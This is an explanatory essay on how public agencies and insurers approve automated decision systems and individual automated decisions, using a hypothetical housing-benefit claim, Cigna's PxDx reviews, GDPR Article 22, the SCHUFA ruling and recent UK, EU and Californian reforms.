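# Approving Automated Systems and Approving Individual Automated Decisions

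## Two points at which a human can approve an automated decision

Tax offices, benefits agencies, immigration services and business registries use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that officials then make. A human can approve such a decision at two points. In system approval, a senior official approves the whole system before the agency uses it on real cases. In case sign-off, an official approves each decision before it takes effect. Some agencies do both and some do neither. The choice affects who can notice a mistake and who has to explain it afterwards.

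### One claim, from application to appeal

A hypothetical national agency uses software to decide 10 million housing benefit claims a year. By law, a person who lives alone qualifies if she earns less than €250 a week at the time of the claim. One claimant cleans rooms in a seaside hotel. She earned €15,600 over the past year, most of it in the summer, but she should get the benefit because she earns only €120 in the winter week when she applies.

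The agency's work starts a year earlier, when a team of policy officers and programmers turns the statute into software, runs it on old claims and writes up the results. The agency's deputy director reads the file, asks for some changes and signs a document that lets the system go live. That signature is the system approval, and the deputy director is the approving official.

In January the cleaner fills in the form online. The software fetches her wage record from the tax office, divides the year's earnings by 52 to get €300 a week, and proposes a refusal because the limit is €250. If the agency uses case sign-off, a case reviewer then opens the claim and either lets the refusal stand or replaces it with an award. Replacing the proposed decision is called an override. The letter goes out only after this review. Without case sign-off, the software sends the letter itself.

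The cleaner can ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to a tribunal. People look at her claim at both stages and can correct the decision, but this does not count as approval because by then the refusal has taken effect and her rent is due. They also see only the claims of those who complain.

The mistake here was using average earnings over the year when the law requires current earnings. The deputy director and the case reviewer could each have caught it or missed it. The deputy director could have found it in the specification, as one line among several hundred, and prevented it for every seasonal worker in the country. The case reviewer could have found it by opening a payslip, but that would have corrected it for only one worker.

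### What counts as an automated decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing an application for a permit or benefit, admitting someone to the country, allowing a drug onto the market, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The refusal of the cleaner's claim is an administrative decision, but the same agency's research into next year's rents is not.

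An automated decision system is software that makes an administrative decision or assists the human who makes it. Automation is full when the system decides about a person on its own, and partial when it contributes to a human's decision. The Government of Canada counts automation as partial even when the system only produces a score, a recommendation, or a summary that an officer reads before deciding.

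Countries differ on what counts as automated decision-making. The Canadian guide leaves out software that only automates a calculation or applies a plain statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a manual for Australian federal agencies, includes a system that works out a payment from a formula in legislation. Finnish usage is narrower than both. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) uses the term only where no officer verifies and approves the decision. Software that drafts a decision for an officer to finish therefore meets the Canadian and Australian definitions but not the Finnish one. The broad sense is more useful for comparing kinds of approval. An agency might well classify the division by 52, which caused the cleaner's claim to fail, as a "calculation".

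Partial automation and case sign-off are easy to confuse. The Canadian guide's examples of partial automation include a system that makes the final decision, which an officer then reviews. That review is case sign-off if it happens before the decision letter goes out and the officer can change the outcome, but quality control if it happens a month later. Human involvement also matters legally in Europe, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

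System approval can come too late. The Government of Canada treats a system as in production once it affects real clients, and even a small pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about some of them. An agency that pilots a system on live claims and seeks approval afterwards has used an unapproved system in decisions about the people in the pilot.

### Four combinations

Since the two approvals happen at different times and usually involve different people, an agency can have either without the other. Real examples exist of all four arrangements:

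- Neither: for systems that Canada's directive, in its 2023 text, puts at its two lower impact levels, software may decide without direct human involvement and nobody has to approve the system's operation.
- System approval only: PRH decides some applications with no officer checking the individual case, under a published "deployment decision", the formal act by which a Finnish authority puts an automated procedure into use.
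- Case sign-off only: elsewhere in the same office, software drafts the decision and an officer verifies and finalises it, which Finnish law does not treat as automated decision-making.
- Both: at Canada's two higher impact levels, the head of the department or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system, and a human must still make each final decision.

Even when neither approval is required, somebody always chooses to switch the software on. At the lowest level, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes a senior official responsible for assessing the system's likely effects and arranging tests for bias before launch. It does not require a separate approval from someone whose job is to accept or reject the system.

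### Answerability, liability and blame

People who ask who is accountable when an automated decision goes wrong can mean several things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and Bovens requires only that they be possible. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum, because a parliament can act on the findings.

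Answerability is a plainer word for accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* limits it to the first step, giving reasons.

Under the narrow definition, publishing information does not make anyone answerable, because readers at large are not a forum that can demand a reply. Our imaginary agency could put all of its software online and still owe nobody an explanation. Approval also differs from accountability in this sense, because accountability concerns past conduct and approval controls what happens next. Signing can still settle in advance whom a forum will summon, and an official who expects a summons may read the file more carefully.

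Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to paying damages. Blame is the judgement that someone was at fault, whether or not they had to explain or pay anything. Suppose the cleaner loses her flat because of the refusal. A court orders the agency to compensate her, so the agency is liable, though no individual pays. A parliamentary committee requires the director to explain the division by 52, so he is answerable, even if he took the job after the launch. The newspapers blame the contractor who wrote that line of code, though the contractor may have followed the specification exactly.

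Bovens discusses the underlying difficulty as "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its highest official, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to his or her own part. Bovens considers the last option by far the fairest when punishment is at stake. It is also the one that requires the forum to work out what each person contributed, and software adds more contributors: those who wrote the rules, those who supplied the data, those who tested the system and those who signed.

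### Delegated power and software

Officials rarely hold power in their own right. In a parliamentary system, as Bovens describes it, voters hand authority to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to the one before. In English law, under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, an official's decision on a minister's behalf is legally the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, points out that this is not delegation, because the official acts as the minister's alter ego. But according to Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, only the minister or departmental employees may use a power that Parliament gave to the minister, unless legislation lets others do so, and whoever holds a discretion must not "fetter" it by binding themselves in advance.

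Software fits this scheme badly because it is neither a minister nor an employee, and no committee can question it. Where a statute leaves room for judgement, with phrases such as "the Secretary may" or "fit and proper person", a fixed rule looks much like a fetter on that judgement. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) says that public law in England and Wales developed to hold human officials to account, and lists as unanswered whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Australia addresses the gap by statute, one scheme at a time. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's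 federal bills, says that a system needs express legislative authority before it makes an administrative decision, and that the provision must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

### What an approving official can know in advance

A case reviewer has a specific claim to examine, while an official approving the system has only a description of it and test results. How much those reveal depends on the kind of software.

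Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as "if weekly earnings are below €250, award". People exercise judgement when they write the rules, rather than when each decision is made. An approving official, or a lawyer on the official's behalf, can check the rules against the statute and work out what the system will do with any given set of facts. Surprises come from wrong data or from a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test. A wrong rule produces a wrong decision for everyone it applies to. OPC lists a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short time among the risks of automation, and the division by 52 would produce errors in this way.

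A statistical model scores each new claim using a program's estimates, from old claims, of how strongly each feature goes with some outcome, rather than a condition someone wrote down. Suppose the agency uses one to flag claims that may contain false statements, and tests it on 10,000 old claims that investigators have already checked. The model flags 400 claims, of which 300 contain a false statement and 100 are in order (false positives). It misses another 200 that contain a false statement (false negatives). The approving official now knows the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong, which depends on the set of cases counted. It is 3% of all the claims tested but 25% of the claims flagged. The official does not know which of next year's claimants will be wrongly flagged, and the figures hold only as long as new claims resemble the old ones.

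Language-model agents are the newest of the three. A language model is a statistical model trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model with tools, so it can open the cleaner's uploaded payslips, look up her record, decide what to check next and draft the letter. The Government of Canada lists generative AI among the techniques its directive covers, and its examples include a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers. The approving official cannot read an agent's rules, as they could with fixed-rule software, or rely on a short list of inputs and a single score. The inputs are whatever claimants choose to write, the agent picks its steps as it goes, and it may handle the same claim differently on two runs. Test results still count as evidence, but they cover a much smaller share of the situations the system might encounter. The official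 can be more certain about which databases the agent can open and whether it can send a refusal or only draft one.

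## How the number of decisions limits human review

An agency that wants case sign-off on every claim needs R = N × t / H reviewers, where N is the number of decisions a year, t is the hours a reviewer spends on each decision, and H is the hours one reviewer works in a year.

The housing agency in the running example decides 10 million claims a year. Suppose a case reviewer needs 15 minutes to open a claim, read the payslips and check the result, and works 1,600 hours a year. To review every claim, the agency would need about 1,563 reviewers (10,000,000 × 0.25 / 1,600). At €60,000 a year each, they would cost about €94 million a year, or a little over €9 a claim.

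The same formula gives the time per claim when the staff is fixed. With 100 reviewers, t = 100 × 1,600 / 10,000,000 hours, or about 58 seconds. In that time a reviewer can see that the software proposes a refusal and that €300 is more than €250. She probably can't open the cleaner's payslips and notice that the €300 is an average over the year. If the 100 reviewers spent 15 minutes on each claim, they would review 640,000 claims, and the other 9.36 million would wait or go without review.

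The formula is optimistic because it leaves out training, supervisors and the winter rush. It also accounts only for time, and a reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a mistake.

### Volumes in practice

The US Internal Revenue Service processed more than 266 million tax returns and other forms and closed about 505,000 audits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its annual Data Book. Reading all 266 million forms at 15 minutes each would take more than 41,000 reviewers.

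Kela, the Finnish Social Insurance Institution, works on a smaller scale. In 2018 it processed 1.9 million applications for basic social assistance and 1.3 million for unemployment benefits, according to The Nomad Today. About 20% of Kela's decision-making was automated, with about 80% planned under a new information system, according to *Clear News* (2026), Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's unofficial English copy of a bulletin by the public broadcaster Yle. Counts like these depend on what an agency treats as a decision. Kela's *Summary of data on benefit decisions* (2025) notes that some of the social assistance cases it counts often have no separate application.

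The largest official count of decisions covers private companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give a reason each time they remove or restrict something a user has posted, and send a copy to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In the 180 days to early September 2026, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion of these statements, about 21 million a day, and reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Spending one minute on each decision would take roughly 80,000 full-time reviewers. The blogger Kieran Maynard found that Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings, so most of the decisions have little to do with political speech.

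### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of case sign-off at great speed also comes from a private company, Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. For more than a decade, Cigna has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each acceptable. When a bill pairs a test or treatment with a diagnosis not listed for it, software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

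In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one put the pace at 50 claims in 10 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of work, compared with 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

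Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it built the system to speed up payment of correctly coded claims. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also says that the review happens only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

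Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

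The ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, so the judge took the 1.2-second figure as true without testing it. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had played no part in the refusals of three of the six plaintiffs, and he dismissed all six claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. Two named plaintiffs remained by late August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They have not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, and trial is set for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

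If the reported figures are right, case sign-off at Cigna was a formality. A licensed doctor signed every refusal before it took effect and could change it, but did not have time to find a reason to do so.

### Ways of rationing review

An agency that can't review every claim has to choose which ones a human reviews. The table applies four common arrangements to the housing agency. In this example, the agency refuses 2 million claims, the software marks 500,000 as doubtful, a batch holds 50 claims, and 5% of refused claimants appeal. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each claim, appeal or batch.

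| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Who gets no individual review |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves, staff decide refusals | 313 | People awarded too little, and people paid by mistake |
| Staff see only doubtful claims | 78 | Anyone whose claim the software wrongly treats as clear |
| Staff sign claims in batches | 31 | Anyone who differs from the rest of her batch |
| Staff review only on appeal | 16 | Anyone who does not appeal |

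Reserving human review for refusals is attractive because a wrongly refused claimant suffers at once. Mela (2025), the Finnish farmers' pension institution, adopted a deployment decision under which software grants old-age pensions to applicants who meet the statutory conditions. Wrong approvals can still do harm, for instance when an agency pays too much and later wants the money back. Human review also doesn't protect claimants if reviewers spend only a second on each refusal. Cigna describes PxDx as a way of approving claims automatically, with doctors signing the refusals.

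Finnish agencies sometimes use software to issue refusals. When a change in the law moved students off general housing allowance in August 2025, Kela (2025) used a software robot to end their payments, including a mass run in July for students who had not yet received a decision. Under another deployment decision, Kela uses software to refuse social assistance for missed health appointment fees. Kela's legal justification is that such matters need no case-by-case discretion. The cleaner's refusal might well need none either, since the income limit is a fixed sum.

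Sending only doubtful claims to staff would not help her either. The tax office holds a complete wage record for her and the division by 52 gives a clear answer, so the software would not flag her claim.

Batches make sense when the claims are alike, as when 50 students lose the same allowance on the same day under the same law. A reviewer who checks the shared rule and opens a few of the files has done part of a sample audit. The claims in PxDx batches had much less in common. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. The company's reviewer would have seen this by glancing at the result.

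Reviewing decisions only on appeal takes the least work because so few people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. One patient who did, Van Terheyden, lost before a second Cigna doctor and then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

The EU similarly lets users of online platforms take complaints to an independent dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People tend to contest decisions they believe are wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate across all decisions. Reviewers also need to see the content at issue. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026)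 that platforms do not provide this content in the vast majority of account suspensions.

### Street-level and system-level bureaucracy

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes who still exercises judgement when staff stop looking at each case. "Street-level bureaucrat" is the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials such as police officers and welfare workers, who deal with the public in person and have considerable freedom in how they apply the rules.

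Bovens and Zouridis followed Dutch student grants and traffic fines as computers took over more of the work. Officials first handled files by hand. Later, in what the two scholars call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials typed the facts into a program that guided them to a decision. In a system-level bureaucracy the computer issues the decision, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

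In this account, discretion moves to the people who turn the statute into software. They make choices such as the division by 52, usually without the scrutiny that a legislature gives to a general rule. This is a strong argument for system approval, because it checks the stage at which people now exercise judgement. The argument applies best to agencies that decide large numbers of similar cases under exact rules, as both Dutch examples did. It applies less well to a child protection office, which still has to send someone to the house.

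### When numbers decide who gets a hearing

American courts faced a version of this problem long before computers. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the adjoining land, according to how much it thought each plot had gained. The owners could object in writing but not in person. The US Supreme Court held that the city owed them a hearing where they could argue their case and, if necessary, present evidence.

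Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a landowner demanded a hearing after Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court rejected the demand. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice, and that they must rely instead on their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

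The reasoning therefore rested on both the number of people affected and whether the decision depended on facts about a particular person. When a decision does depend on such facts, a large caseload has not been enough to defeat the claim to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York City to hold a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments, however many recipients the city had.

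An automated refusal involves both situations. Averaging income over 52 weeks is like the 40% increase because it applies to everyone alike, so system approval suits it. The cleaner's earnings in one winter week are like the gain to a single plot, so someone needs to look at her case. Even case sign-off gives her less than the Denver landowners won, since a reviewer can approve a refusal without speaking to her. Holmes's reassurance is also weaker for software, because voters have very little power over one line in a specification.

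### AI agents and the number of decisions

Language-model agents can raise N in several ways. A claimant's agent can fill in the form, collect the documents and draft an appeal in minutes, so people who would once have given up may apply or appeal. An agency's own agent makes many small choices within one claim, such as whether to ask for another payslip or suspend a payment, and someone has to decide which need sign-off. An agency may also assess claimants more often if each assessment costs little. If the housing agency rechecked every claimant weekly instead of once a year, it would make 520 million decisions a year and need 81,250 reviewers at 15 minutes per decision.

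The 2026 figures from Kela and the European Commission show how large automated caseloads already are, although neither set separates agents from other software. Kela states in its sustainability report for 2025 that its AI principles require a human always to make the final decision when a decision about a customer is significant. As AI prepares more decisions, Kela's choice of which ones to class as significant matters more, because it determines which ones the principles require a human to make.

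### Whether volume forces the choice

Defenders of full automation often argue that there are too many decisions for people to review. This is nearly true for the platforms, since no plausible budget would cover careful human review of 21 million decisions a day. Human review is more feasible for benefits agencies. At 15 minutes each, Kela's 3.2 million applications in 2018 would have needed 500 reviewers, about 6% of the 8,156 people it employed at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because it mixes years and covers only two kinds of benefit, but it suggests that reviewing every application would be expensive but possible.

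Every term in the formula except H depends largely on people's choices. Parliament and the agency's managers set R through the budget. Kela's *Toimintakertomus ja tilinpäätös*, its annual report for 2025, describes a €45 million savings target, a further one-off cut of €50 million, and staff reductions to help meet them. Legislators influence t, because a reviewer can check a decision faster when the rule behind it is simple. They also add to N when they replace benefits. In May 2026, a new unemployment benefit replaced two older ones, and Kela used software to issue the decisions that moved claimants to it.

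An organisation can also increase the number of decisions by choice. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It then estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

Insisting on human review also harms some people. If the housing agency reviews every claim with too few staff, the cleaner waits months for an answer while her rent falls due. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* (2024), the tax lawyer Stephen Daly argues that the rule of law requires public authorities to decide quickly and consistently, and that AI can help them do so. The cleaner needs a correct decision, but she also needs it before she loses the flat.

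## Human sign-off on each decision: legal duties and procedure

Suppose the housing agency hires enough case reviewers to spend 15 minutes on the cleaner's claim before it sends the refusal. Whether that time helps her depends on what the reviewer can see and change. It also depends on what the law counts as a human decision, since an agency may be tempted to have someone sign the refusal without reviewing the claim.

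### Inside one case sign-off

The reviewer starts with a file that shows, at a minimum, the proposed refusal and the two figures behind it, €300 a week and the limit of €250. With only those, the reviewer can check only that 300 is more than 250, which software almost never gets wrong. To catch other errors, the reviewer needs the wage record, the payslips the cleaner uploaded and the rule used to calculate the €300. If a statistical model made the proposal, the file should also list the kinds of claim the model tends to get wrong.

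The reviewer then has to check whether the facts are right, whether the statute bases the decision on those facts, whether the software applied the rule correctly, and whether the law leaves any room for judgement. The cleaner's wage record is accurate, so a reviewer who checks only the facts will miss the averaging.

According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, British and EU data protection guidance requires reviewers to check the system's recommendation actively, consider all the available input data, and weigh and interpret the result.

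The reviewer then accepts the proposal, overrides it or asks for more evidence. A formal power to override can still be hard to use. If an award needs a paragraph of reasons and a supervisor's consent, while a refusal needs one click, a reviewer with a long queue has a strong incentive to refuse. Unless someone reports the override to the people who maintain the software, the next seasonal worker will get the same wrong proposal.

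In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part. A name and a time stamp show only that somebody clicked. A more useful record would include what was on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, the software version, and the reason for the outcome. Outsiders could question the reviews at Cigna because internal documents showed how long each one took.

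A signature on a refusal may mean only that an authorised official adopts it as the agency's decision. Claimants are likely to take it to mean that someone examined the claim and believes the refusal is correct. An agency can remove the ambiguity by printing what the reviewer is asserting next to the button, such as "I have compared the income figure with the claimant's evidence for the week of the claim." A reviewer who rushed and skipped that comparison would know the statement was false. Under either reading, the signature does not cover how the software treats other claims, which is the responsibility of the official who approved the software.

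### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the main European rule on automated decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a housing benefit, for example, has a legal effect.

An organisation may decide by software alone only when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must lay down suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

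A benefits agency usually has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. So although Article 22 doesn't require case sign-off as such, in practice a human must sign off on each decision unless a law authorises full automation.

This gives organisations an incentive to involve a human, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated and the Article 22 safeguards fall away. If the human's part is real, the claimant gets a review in advance instead of one on request. If it is a formality, she may get neither, apart from any appeal other law gives her. The ICO has long held that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped".

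Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 also restrict "solely" automated decisions. Green thinks human oversight rules do harm because they make people comfortable with a faulty system when a human is nominally in charge, and let agencies and vendors blame the junior staff who sign. He would require the agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This is a demanding form of system approval. His argument depends heavily on evidence that reviewers miss errors, and it is weaker against a law that specifies what the reviewer must do than against one that only forbids "solely" automated decisions.

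### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how the law applies when one organisation computes a score and another makes the formal decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but kept the weights of the individual factors secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

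The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The deciding factor was the pattern of outcomes. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

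The Court worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ would get no explanation of its logic. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judges saw this as "a risk of circumventing Article 22" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

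Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law supplied an exception. The Court did not rule that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful.

Under the ruling, a loan officer's signature on every refusal does not take the score outside Article 22 if a low score nearly always leads to refusal. The same reasoning could apply to the public sector. Suppose a contractor gives the housing agency a fraud score for each claimant, and reviewers stop payment in 98% of high-scoring cases. The contractor may then be making automated decisions about claimants it never deals with.

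The ruling's scope is less clear. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and its worry about a gap is weaker where one agency both computes the score and decides. Reviewers might also agree with the score often because it is good and they have checked it.

### Reform in the UK and the EU

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British agency may now generally let software decide alone, provided the agency tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive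 data, such as medical evidence in a disability claim.

The Act also defines the disputed term "solely automated" to mean that there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

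The ICO's draft guidance explains the definition through five criteria. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The human should also have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The criteria apply to every decision about a person, before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. By the same logic, the deputy director's signature on the housing system would not make the cleaner's refusal a human decision.

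In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision of its own when it works out someone's benefit by profiling, but not when it simply applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. This distinction could matter a good deal to benefits agencies. The cleaner's refusal doesn't fit either example neatly. Dividing by 52 and comparing the result with €250 looks like applying a set rule, and on that reading she would get none of the new safeguards, even though the rule is wrong for every seasonal worker.

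The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

In the EU, the original Article 22 still applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, the member states appeared to have dropped the change in their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*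 (2026).

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Any part of the text can still change until the institutions agree. The package's amendments to the AI Act are separate and have been in force since July.

### Laws that require a human only for refusals

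Under Canada's directive, whether a human must make the final decision depends on the system's likely effects, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns designing high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Some laws instead apply to particular outcomes. California's SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on that ground, as quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

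Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may refuse or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity, but the insurer's other staff may approve one. The professional must review the patient's medical history and other records before refusing or modifying a request, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

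That last duty makes SB 1120 stricter than a law that only requires human involvement. The law specifies the reviewer's qualifications and the evidence the reviewer must consider, so a court can check compliance against a log of the files the reviewer opened. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds has not reviewed the patient's medical history. One drawback of the law is that it doesn't require anyone to check approvals.

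The UK's rules on automated decisions are milder for the police and other law enforcement bodies, covering only adverse effects, while its general rules cover legal effects of any kind.

### Review before the decision or afterwards

The laws differ most in when they bring in a human:

| Law | When a human must act |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions |
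| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | On request afterwards; before the decision for some uses of sensitive data |
| UK law enforcement rules | As above, but without a request if telling the person would, for example, harm an investigation |
| California SB 1120 | Before any refusal on grounds of medical necessity |

Reviewing a decision afterwards has the advantage that the claimant takes part. The cleaner knows that she earns €120 a week in winter and can say so, while a reviewer has to notice it in the file. When review is on request, staff also spend their time on decisions that somebody disputes.

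The drawback of reviewing only contested decisions is that most mistakes never reach a reviewer. Suppose 100,000 of the housing agency's 2 million refusals are wrong, 10% of the wrongly refused claimants contest the decision, and all of them win. The agency corrects 10,000 mistakes and 90,000 stand. Reviewing all 2 million refusals beforehand corrects more only if reviewers catch over 10% of the wrong ones. If 5% of all refused claimants contest, rightly or wrongly, it also takes 20 times the staff. So the case for requiring review before the decision depends on how good reviewers are at catching errors and on the harm people suffer while they wait, including harm that is hard to reverse on appeal, such as losing a flat.

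The law enforcement rules in the table contain a useful compromise. A police force that withholds the usual safeguards must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected doesn't have to ask for this and may not even know about it.

### Three reviewers at the boundary

A clerk may have the power to override the software but never use it. If she signs 6,400 claims a year, at 15 minutes each, and the software is wrong on 1% of them, she approves about 64 wrong proposals a year. But if the software is almost never wrong, a careful reviewer would have much the same record. The override count can't show whether she reviews carefully without an independent estimate of the error rate, which the agency could get by rechecking a sample of claims or slipping in files with known mistakes.

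The legal answer depends on which test applies. The UK rules for the intelligence services treat a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, and this clerk has that opportunity. The ICO's general test depends on whether she actually reviews the decision, so her authority to change it is not enough. *OQ v Land Hessen* supports the same approach, because the Court looked at what usually happened after a low score. An agency with such a clerk should expect to have to prove that she reads the files.

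A clerk who sees only the score is an easier case to judge. He may have full authority and plenty of time, but he has no other information to check the score against, so any override would be a guess. He fails the ICO's requirement to take into account the data behind the decision. If the score comes from another organisation, the CJEU's ruling suggests that the score itself is the decision. His review would count if he were given the payslips and the claimant's own account and read them.

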